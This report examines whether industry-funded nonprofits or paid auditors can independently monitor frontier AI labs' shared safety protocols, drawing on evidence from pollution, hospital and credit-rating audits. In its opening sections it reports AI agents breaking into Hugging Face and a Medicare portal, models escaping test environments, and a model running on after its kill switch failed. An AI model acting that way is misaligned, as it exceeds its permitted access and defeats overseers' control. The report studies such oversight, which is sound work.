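# Industry-funded nonprofits as monitors of shared AI safety protocols: independence, access and coverage

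## What the labs have proposed, and what a monitor would do

An industry-funded safety monitor is an organisation that companies pay to check whether they follow shared safety rules. In the United States, brokerage firms, nuclear power operators and hospitals have had versions of this arrangement for decades. In 2026 the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, known as labs, began planning one. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. Separately, six companies have told the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

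A run of accidents with agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction, made the plans urgent. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, during a security test. That break-in set off the latest push for safety rules, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. More disclosures followed in September. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had got out of their test environments, and some of those models reached live systems, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026) by the London law firm Fladgate.

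### What a shared protocol contains, and how someone would check it

A shared safety protocol is a set of safety rules that several labs agree to follow. A monitor is the body that checks whether they do, and its staff are supervisors. No frontier lab works under a monitored protocol yet, but recent pledges give a fair idea of what one would contain. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. When BetaKit wrote, Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce these commitments.

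Australia wants similar rules in law. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they would include security controls, independent evaluation, published safety frameworks and rapid notification of incidents.

Suppose a protocol contains this rule on incident notification, invented here for illustration: *a lab must tell the monitor within 72 hours of discovering that one of its models has entered a computer system without permission.* If the lab sends a report, the monitor can easily check whether it was on time by comparing when it was sent with when the lab's staff first noticed the problem. That requires looking at the lab's internal incident records and perhaps talking to the engineer who opened the record.

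Incidents that a lab never reports are the hard case for supervisors. To find them, supervisors need some view of what the models did, including models the public has never used. Several of the 2026 escapes happened during tests. Others could happen in internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Supervisors therefore need activity logs from training, testing and internal use, and the skill to read them. They also need to examine the lab's own detection systems, because the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from discovery and a lab that looks less carefully will discover fewer incidents.

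Fladgate cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. No monitor of plausible size could read all of those, so it would have to agree with the labs beforehand on what counts as an incident and then examine a sample.

An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 23 September. The Australian government later described the disclosure as inadequate, according to Piper Alderman. A 72-hour deadline would at least have set a date by which disclosure was due, but it would have done little if OpenAI's staff had themselves noticed the access late.

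Other rules need different checks. If labs promise to let outsiders test each model before release, the monitor needs the model itself some weeks before launch and enough computing power to run the tests. If labs promise that they can switch off a misbehaving agent, someone has to watch them try. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A monitor that had read only the written shutdown policy could not have predicted that failure.

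Nearly all of this depends on privileged access, meaning access to models, records, systems or staff that the public and ordinary customers do not have. Employee-level access, at the high end, is close to what a lab's own staff have for similar work.

### Four kinds of body

Several sorts of organisation do something near this work already, and news reports tend to run them together.

A trade association's members fund it, sit on its board and use it to share information and talk to governments. It has no power to examine them. A standards body writes technical rules, for instance on how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and can leave others to check compliance.

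An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety practices, usually under a contract with that one lab. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the lab for a period and use its internal systems. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. AI labs keep citing one such organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States.

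These bodies would respond differently to the unreported break-in described earlier. A trade association would probably hear about it from the member in confidence, or not at all. A standards body might use the case to improve its next set of rules. An embedded evaluator could well discover the break-in, but it could tell only those its contract allows, and it would not know whether other labs had the same problem. A self-regulatory organisation is the only one of these bodies that would normally have a rule against failing to report such an incident, a right to inspect every member and a penalty to apply, though it might not use them.

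A government can also monitor the labs itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models, and Australia proposes a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. Because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this possibility in a commentary on one developer's policy blueprint. The labs' current plans call for private monitoring instead, so it is up to them to show that a body they pay for can match what a public one would do.

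### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a nonprofit funded by its member companies, whose representatives sit on its board. In the terms above, it is a trade association, although it works on safety and its output is mostly technical. It publishes papers on how to test models and manage their risks, and it gives members a channel for warning each other about threats and vulnerabilities.

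The Forum does not inspect its members. It has no supervisors in their offices and issues no findings on whether a particular member kept a particular promise. That is not a fault in a trade association, but it means the labs have had a shared safety organisation for three years without having a monitor. A second organisation, whatever its name, would not automatically be a monitor either.

A person who had taken part in the Forum's work made much the same complaint about the new plans, arguing that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating an institution that may not solve the problem. The remark appears in 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This article is the fullest available secondhand account of the reporting on the plans.

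### How the plan for a new authority came about

The public history starts with a proposal by Demis Hassabis, which 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) dates to 14 July 2026. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He wanted a new American organisation to test the strongest AI models before their public release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, with FINRA as the model.

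He wrote that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), because such a body must hire world-class technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. That is a good reason, but under this arrangement the labs would pay for their own supervision, which causes most of the difficulties with a lab-funded monitor.

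On 2 June President Trump issued a lighter measure, an order asking AI developers to let federal officials review their models early. The review is voluntary, and its length was cut from 90 days in an earlier version to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In August the White House discussed its framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government checks for or whether a lab passed.

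Unnamed sources say the White House considered a stronger federal scheme, a public-private body for AI, and drafted an executive order to create it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The two explanations are compatible but not independent, since both writers were relaying the same report in The Information, a technology news outlet. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

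### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that the industry should slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, and he set out three steps, which Fladgate summarises:

- Labs give third-party evaluators permanent access, so that the evaluators can verify safety measures.
- The frontier labs coordinate with one another on common safety standards.
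- Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate.

Anthropic committed to the plan for evaluators without waiting for other labs. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Amodei promised them "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that day that his company would do the same. Hassabis backed the essay and pointed readers to his July proposal. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another frontier lab, also agreed and suggested that competing labs test each other's models before release.

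Evaluators with deep access to one lab are not yet a monitor, because Anthropic and OpenAI can choose different evaluators and nothing obliges those evaluators to apply the same test. A common protocol would come from the coordination step, which is also the step critics have objected to. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that labs could cooperate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that the effort could look like an attempt to shield themselves from competition. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

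Gomez's "cartel" complaint was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and his company later signed the Paris call. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether and believes each company should answer for the safety of its own products. A monitor might satisfy Gomez if, for example, it gave smaller developers a say in the rules, but probably no design would satisfy Zuckerberg.

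### What the new body would do, and whether it exists

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing people who spoke to The Information, that the three labs were talking before Amodei's essay appeared. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea for a self-regulatory body similar to FINRA, which grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Apart from that statement and Hassabis's own posts, there is little else on the record.

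The details come from unnamed people. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan relayed the story four days later for the technology site TNW and noted that TNW had not verified it.

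According to 李's account of the report, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment and write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn each lab's existing voluntary promises into definite standards of practice, and it would certify independent auditors so that a lab could not hire just anyone to audit it.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests to the government's, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Membership was also undecided, and the group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta.

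If SAFA only writes standards and certifies auditors, it is a standards body, and each lab will still pick and pay the people who examine it. If it runs its own tests and inspections, it starts to look like a monitor. Even then it would need some way to respond to a lab that fails, and Stan found that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. FINRA, the supposed model, works under a federal agency, but the reported plan for SAFA includes no such oversight.

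The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and other senior posts suggest that the labs want political weight. They include:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
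- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The group had considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has already worked with Anthropic. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat reports that the companies approached Krishnan and Prabhakar about the top job. But 李 reports that the group had not formally contacted some of the people on the list, and that some may no longer be in the running.

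As of early December 2026, SAFA remains a plan. None of the three companies is known to have announced a launch, and no major news organisation is known to have reported one. There is no public charter, budget or board.

### The White House Accord

A different set of promises has moved faster. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump. Duball reports that its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though most people call it the White House Accord. Its four points, in substance, commit the companies to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, give the staff who oversee those controls enough authority, bring in independent auditors, and have an independent committee of the board review progress.

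The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He also told reporters that it is very hard for somebody from outside to get into models this complex, even though the White House announced outside audits that same day. Zuckerberg called the commitments a start.

The Accord had no dates at first. Then the administration's AI task force, which had adopted a charter in mid-October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. The Singapore broadcaster CNA carried the main points of the White House statement. (The list of companies now had SpaceX in place of its AI business, xAI.)

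| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
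| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the statement, including that the technical controls should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity.

A Semafor report, excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but calls the Accord nonbinding. The dates help because others can now see when a company misses one. Still, the commitments are weaker than they look in the table. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the December deadline is for hiring an auditor and that there is no date for finishing an audit. Faisal, who writes for a small technology site, also reports that the task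 force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. CNA's account of the meeting does not include that detail, so it needs confirmation.

The published milestones also leave open whether the "minimum internal standards" will be the same at every company. If each lab writes its own, the six auditors will each apply a different standard, and there will be no shared protocol to monitor. The labs reportedly want SAFA to certify auditors, among other jobs, but it may not exist until some time in 2027, and the signatories must hire their auditors by the end of December. The first auditors will probably start work before anyone has decided what qualifications they need.

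The labs have two arrangements, a common authority that is still only a proposal and a set of company auditors who are about to start work. In both, the companies being examined would supply most or all of the money, and the examiners can see only what a lab lets them see. Can such a body be independent of the companies that fund it, and can it see enough inside a lab to know whether the lab has followed the rules?

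## How being paid by the audited company changes an auditor's findings

A lab that pays for its own audit can get a lenient one without asking. The auditor wants to be hired again and knows what the client would like to read, and any report on safety practices involves many small judgements that could go either way. Economists have measured this effect in other industries, including through a large field experiment in India, where the regulator had come to regard company-paid audits as useless for enforcement.

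### Four ways money reaches a finding

Payment by the audited company can influence the findings before an audit begins, because the company chooses the auditor. If three evaluators bid for a lab's contract and one is known for lenient reports, the lab can hire that one without anyone acting dishonestly. An evaluator that hopes to have its contract renewed next year also has a reason to be lenient in this year's report.

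An evaluator that also sells the lab something else, such as security consulting, has more to lose from a harsh report, because it could lose both lines of business. An individual examiner who would like a job at the lab also has a reason to please it, even if the examiner's employer has no financial interest in the result.

Recent proposals for AI auditing aim to address separately the different ways payment can influence findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends limits on the other services an auditor may sell to a lab, public registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and labs. It defines revenue from a client as "material" when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that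 depends on the outcome.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. It has four levels, from lowest to highest: self-review, a second team in the same reporting line, a separate organisation that the audited company pays, and an auditor whom another party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms today are at the third level, where the company pays. The auditors due under the White House Accord will be at that level too, unless someone other than the company chooses and pays them.

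What does a bent finding look like? Take the invented 72-hour rule for reporting break-ins, and suppose an evaluator learns that the lab's staff noticed a break-in on a Monday and reported it the following Monday. Writing "Friday" in place of the first Monday would be falsification. But the evaluator has easier options:

- It could have agreed at the outset to look only at incidents the lab itself had classed as serious, so that this one never came up.
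- It could write that the lab "notified the monitor on completing its internal review", which is true and leaves out the deadline.
- It could deliver the report a month after the lab's next big launch, when fewer people will care.

Someone who checked a softened audit report against the lab's records would find no false statements, so softening is much harder to detect than falsification, and harder to punish once detected.

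### When a softer report pays

A simple inequality captures the auditor's temptation. An auditor gains by softening a report when:

(rise in the chance of renewal) × (value of the contract) > (chance of being caught) × (loss if caught)

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor has a 50% chance of renewal after an honest report and a 90% chance after a softened one. The contract is worth $10m, and an auditor caught softening would lose $20m in other business and legal costs. The expected gain from softening is 0.4 × $10m, or $4m. The auditor is therefore financially better off reporting honestly only if the chance of being caught exceeds $4m / $20m, or 20%.

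The threshold moves a long way when the figures change. All of these are illustrative too:

| Situation | Rise in chance of renewal | Value at stake | Loss if caught | Honesty pays if the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 40 points | $10m | $20m | 20% |
| The lab also buys $20m of other services | 40 points | $30m | $20m | 60% |
| The auditor only shades the wording, so the penalty is mild | 40 points | $10m | $5m | 80% |
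| Somebody else assigns the auditor, whatever it reported last time | 0 points | $10m | $20m | 0% |

"Value" here should mean what the auditor would lose. If the work costs $8m and the staff could move straight to another client, only $2m is at stake and the threshold in the basic case falls to 4%. A small nonprofit that has hired twenty specialists to examine one lab has more at stake, because it cannot shed those salaries quickly and might not survive losing the contract. Working for free does not remove the problem, because the evaluator still needs the lab's permission to see its models. If its research and standing depend on that access, the value of the access should be added to the money on the left-hand side of the inequality.

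Most auditors probably don't deliberately make the calculation in the inequality, but being paid by the audited company can still affect findings. If labs renew the contracts of evaluators whose honest judgements are mild and drop those whose honest judgements are severe, the mild evaluators will have most of the work after a few rounds. Evaluators can also talk themselves into a client's point of view without noticing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on how conflicts of interest and unconscious bias affect AI evaluators' judgement, so for now the best evidence comes from outside AI evaluation.

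### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring plants with high pollution potential to undergo outside audits as well as government inspections (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme did have safeguards that would look respectable in an AI protocol: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

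In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Before the test, plants and auditors told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. The plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, with three visits a year and laboratory tests, cost around 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants were paying, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

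The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this type of audit. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
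- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. This was the backcheck, a second, independent check of a sample of an auditor's work.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit against 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, to compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

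Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers measured, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. A plant that passes narrowly attracts less attention than one with a suspiciously clean record, which would explain why auditors favored numbers just under the limit.

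The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some remained, and readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system than at the plants that had hired them directly. In Gujarat, at least, the same auditors became much more truthful when the terms of their work changed. Duflo and colleagues contrast this with an older argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors, who doubted that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests could stay impartial.

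Average emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the average fall, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, because they were the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where a reading was only slightly over.

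Around 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that share. Truthful auditing cannot help monitor companies that stay outside the scheme.

### What the experiment leaves open about payment

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the result does not isolate the effect of payment, as they acknowledge. They doubt that some of the parts would work alone. Auditors who were paid more but not backchecked could keep the extra money without doing better work. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even with backchecks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, they could not afford to take the measurements.

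Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, since reported pollution in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks helped. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent backcheck, apparently because they realised that their work might be checked.

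The experiment's central pool held money raised for the study, so the plants in the treatment group neither chose nor funded their auditors. The experiment therefore did not test the usual suggestion for an industry-funded AI monitor, which is a pool that the labs fund themselves.

Gujarat has since moved closer to that version. The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, waited three years for the High Court's consent, and in January 2015 began assigning auditors at random for a set fee. According to J-PAL, the companies pay the fee, and software assigns the auditors so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. But the regulator did not adopt the backchecks. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions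 that were practical. It may have left out the rest because of limited money and staff, or because of existing auditors' influence. The adopted reform therefore lacks the part that most directly raises an auditor's chance of being caught, so its results could be weaker than the experiment's.

Other Indian states studied the model but kept their old rules. The national government then issued new audit rules in 2025. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates, lists random assignment among the rules' main features, and Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes strict bars on auditors with financial or professional links to a project. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian auditing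 still needs pooled fees, random assignment with rotation, and repeat audits by regulators, because auditors grow lenient when their income depends on a satisfied client.

### Hospitals and bond ratings

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that inspects and accredits American hospitals, which pay it for the service. Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, treated accredited hospitals as meeting its own safety requirements, so an inspection by a body the hospitals paid could replace a government one. This precedent suggests that nonprofit status may not remove the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the organizations an auditor inspects.

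The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the Commission's findings with those of state inspectors who had visited a sample of the same hospitals. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) reported that the Commission had not identified most of the hospitals where the state inspectors found deficiencies. The trade press article *‘Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,’ expert says* reported that the Commission missed deficiencies in 123 of the 500 hospitals sampled. AAPC, an association of medical coders, citing GAO's report, gave the share as 78% of the hospitals with deficiencies. The missed deficiencies included poor infection control and inadequate fire protection.

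These figures do not show that fees caused the misses. The Commission and the states inspected at different times and in different ways, although the comparison tried to count only problems that probably existed when the Commission visited. Dennis O'Leary, the Commission's president, objected that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements and that the visits predated a new accreditation process. Both sets of numbers can be right, since a hospital can pass nearly every requirement and still fail on fire safety. The comparison does show that an accreditor can overlook serious problems at many of its clients for years, and that people find out when an inspector with no tie to those clients checks.

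A 1965 law made matters worse by giving the Commission special legal status, which let it vouch for hospitals with little federal oversight. The GAO's report prompted a bill to place it under the same supervision as other accreditors. Congress ended the special status in 2008, and the Commission has since had to apply for federal approval. The reform did not end the fees that hospitals pay the Commission.

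Evidence from credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P gave lower grades than Moody's while investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's. Once issuers paid both, S&P's grades rose and the difference disappeared.

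Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, as a conflict of interest would predict. A general change in S&P's method should have affected other bonds too. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result by Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose.

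The 1974 comparison shows that payment changed the ratings, but it is harder to say whether it made them less accurate, because that depends on which bonds later defaulted. An issuer with a contract may tell its agency things it would never tell the public, and the agency might then have good reason to raise a grade.

American reforms since then have mostly left issuers paying for their own ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which issuers had to pay for ratings up front, and later federal legislation restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rate. These measures reduce two of the pressures in the inequality, payment that depends on the grade and income from other services, but a company that wants a good grade can still choose which agency rates it.

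### How far the evidence carries over to AI labs

The first year of the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms, and a single audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so losing one plant cost an auditor little. There are only about five frontier AI labs, and an evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if any one of them left. The financial pressure to keep a client therefore looks stronger in AI than in Gujarat, where the reports were already mostly unreliable.

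Evaluators are also scarce. A lab that has promised an outside audit by a fixed date cannot easily replace an evaluator it dislikes, which gives the evaluator some bargaining power. But scarcity makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone who has ever had a connection with a frontier developer. According to 李, SAFA's planners considered Beth Barnes as scientific adviser, although SAFA might later have to certify METR, the evaluator she runs. Random assignment would also do less than it did in Gujarat, because with five labs and three or four qualified evaluators, each lab would soon know all the evaluators well.

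AI audits may differ most from the Gujarat audits in how easily a finding can be rechecked. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later, measure the same pollutant and learn whether the auditor had been honest. Parts of an AI protocol can be rechecked in a similar way. A second team can check when a lab's engineer opened an incident record, or order another test of the off switch. The findings that matter most to a lab's launch date are much harder to recheck, such as a judgement that a model would give little help to somebody building a biological weapon. Two competent teams could disagree about that in good faith, depending on how hard each had tried to get such help from the model, so an evaluator who softened the conclusion would have almost no chance of being caught.

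A second check can also fail for reasons unrelated to money. Supervisors faced with tens of thousands of incidents will probably use AI models to read the logs, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that a checker built on the same underlying model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their errors are independent, but 5.5% do when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A backcheck that relied on the lab's own model might confirm an evaluator's mistake and make everyone more confident in it.

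Evaluators can also be too harsh. Under the old Gujarat system, an auditor could in principle threaten a plant with a bad report and demand money to withhold it. In AI, bias is likelier to come from evaluators' convictions. Some entered the field because they think the technology is extremely dangerous, while others may want a particular country or company to stay ahead. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. On funding, it mainly recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing their evaluator. This would remove the pressure to please a company in order to be selected or renewed, but it would not address evaluators' convictions.

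### Reputation as a restraint

The standard reply is that auditors have reputations to protect. A lab buys an outside audit because other people will believe it, so a report from an evaluator known for flattering its clients is worth nothing to the lab. In the inequality, reputation increases the auditor's loss if caught, perhaps to the value of the whole firm.

*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that concern for reputation can keep ratings sound whether issuers or investors pay. It attributes distorted ratings more to regulators, who wrote ratings into their rules. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in related work that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

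But an auditor has a reputation with its clients as well as with its readers, and the two can conflict. In Gujarat, auditors benefited from being known among plant owners as lenient. The plants were buying audits because a court required them, and most wanted only the cheapest document that would satisfy the requirement. This fits the theoretical paper's criticism of regulators, that once a rule requires a certificate, companies will pay for one even if nobody believes it. AI labs are now close to that position, because the Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors without saying what an audit must find out or who has to be convinced by it.

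Reputation restrains an auditor when the people who rely on its reports can see them and can reject a weak one in a way that hurts the lab. An insurer could refuse cover, for example, or a government agency could refuse to buy the model. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* finds that the issuer-pays system works efficiently if it can force disclosure and gives distorted information otherwise. A lab that can withhold a bad report risks little by commissioning one. Concentration in the audit market can help, because a large auditor with many clients has more to lose from one scandal than it gains from one contract. Duflo and colleagues accept this but add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliable without a regulator. An AI evaluator with only five labs to serve could be large in its field and still depend on each client.

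Finally, concern for its reputation restrains an auditor only if the truth comes out while the auditor is still around to suffer for it. For some promises it probably will. An evaluator that had praised OpenAI's test environment in June 2026 would have looked foolish after the Hugging Face break-in a month later. Labs and their evaluators will therefore probably be fairly careful about claims that a public accident could disprove. But softening a finding about an incident that never left the lab's own network won't hurt the evaluator's reputation unless somebody with access goes back to look.

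## Choosing how to fund the monitor

The choice of funding depends heavily on who can cut the money off, and how quickly. A lab that cannot choose its auditor can still stop paying for one. A monitor that would run out of money three months after displeasing a lab is in much the same position as an auditor hoping for a renewed contract. With two years of reserves, it could publish an unwelcome report and still be operating to defend it.

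The periods in this table are typical ones, and a contract or statute could change most of them.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from each audited lab | That lab | When the contract ends, often within a year |
| Membership dues | Any member by leaving, or the members together through the budget | At the next yearly renewal |
| Pooled funding by formula | Any lab by leaving, or the labs together by changing the formula | After whatever notice the agreement requires |
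| Endowment or trust | Nobody, for money already paid in; the founder, for later payments | When the money runs low, usually after some years |
| Philanthropy | The donors | When a grant ends, usually after one to three years |
| Levy set by a public authority | The agency that approves it, or the legislature | At the yearly budget, or when the law changes |
| Payment by insurers or customers | The insurers or customers | When a policy or contract comes up for renewal |

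### Fees and membership dues

A fee is the quickest arrangement to set up because it needs only a contract between two organisations. Anthropic chose this arrangement in September 2026, when it announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

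Accenture also has a separate arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in business. Accenture could therefore lose that work as well as the evaluation contract if its report is harsh. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market price for their work, as their counterparts in older industries do. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A lab that disliked Apollo's findings could still hire another evaluator next time. Apollo presents its policy as suitable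 until the field has developed other ways to pay evaluators.

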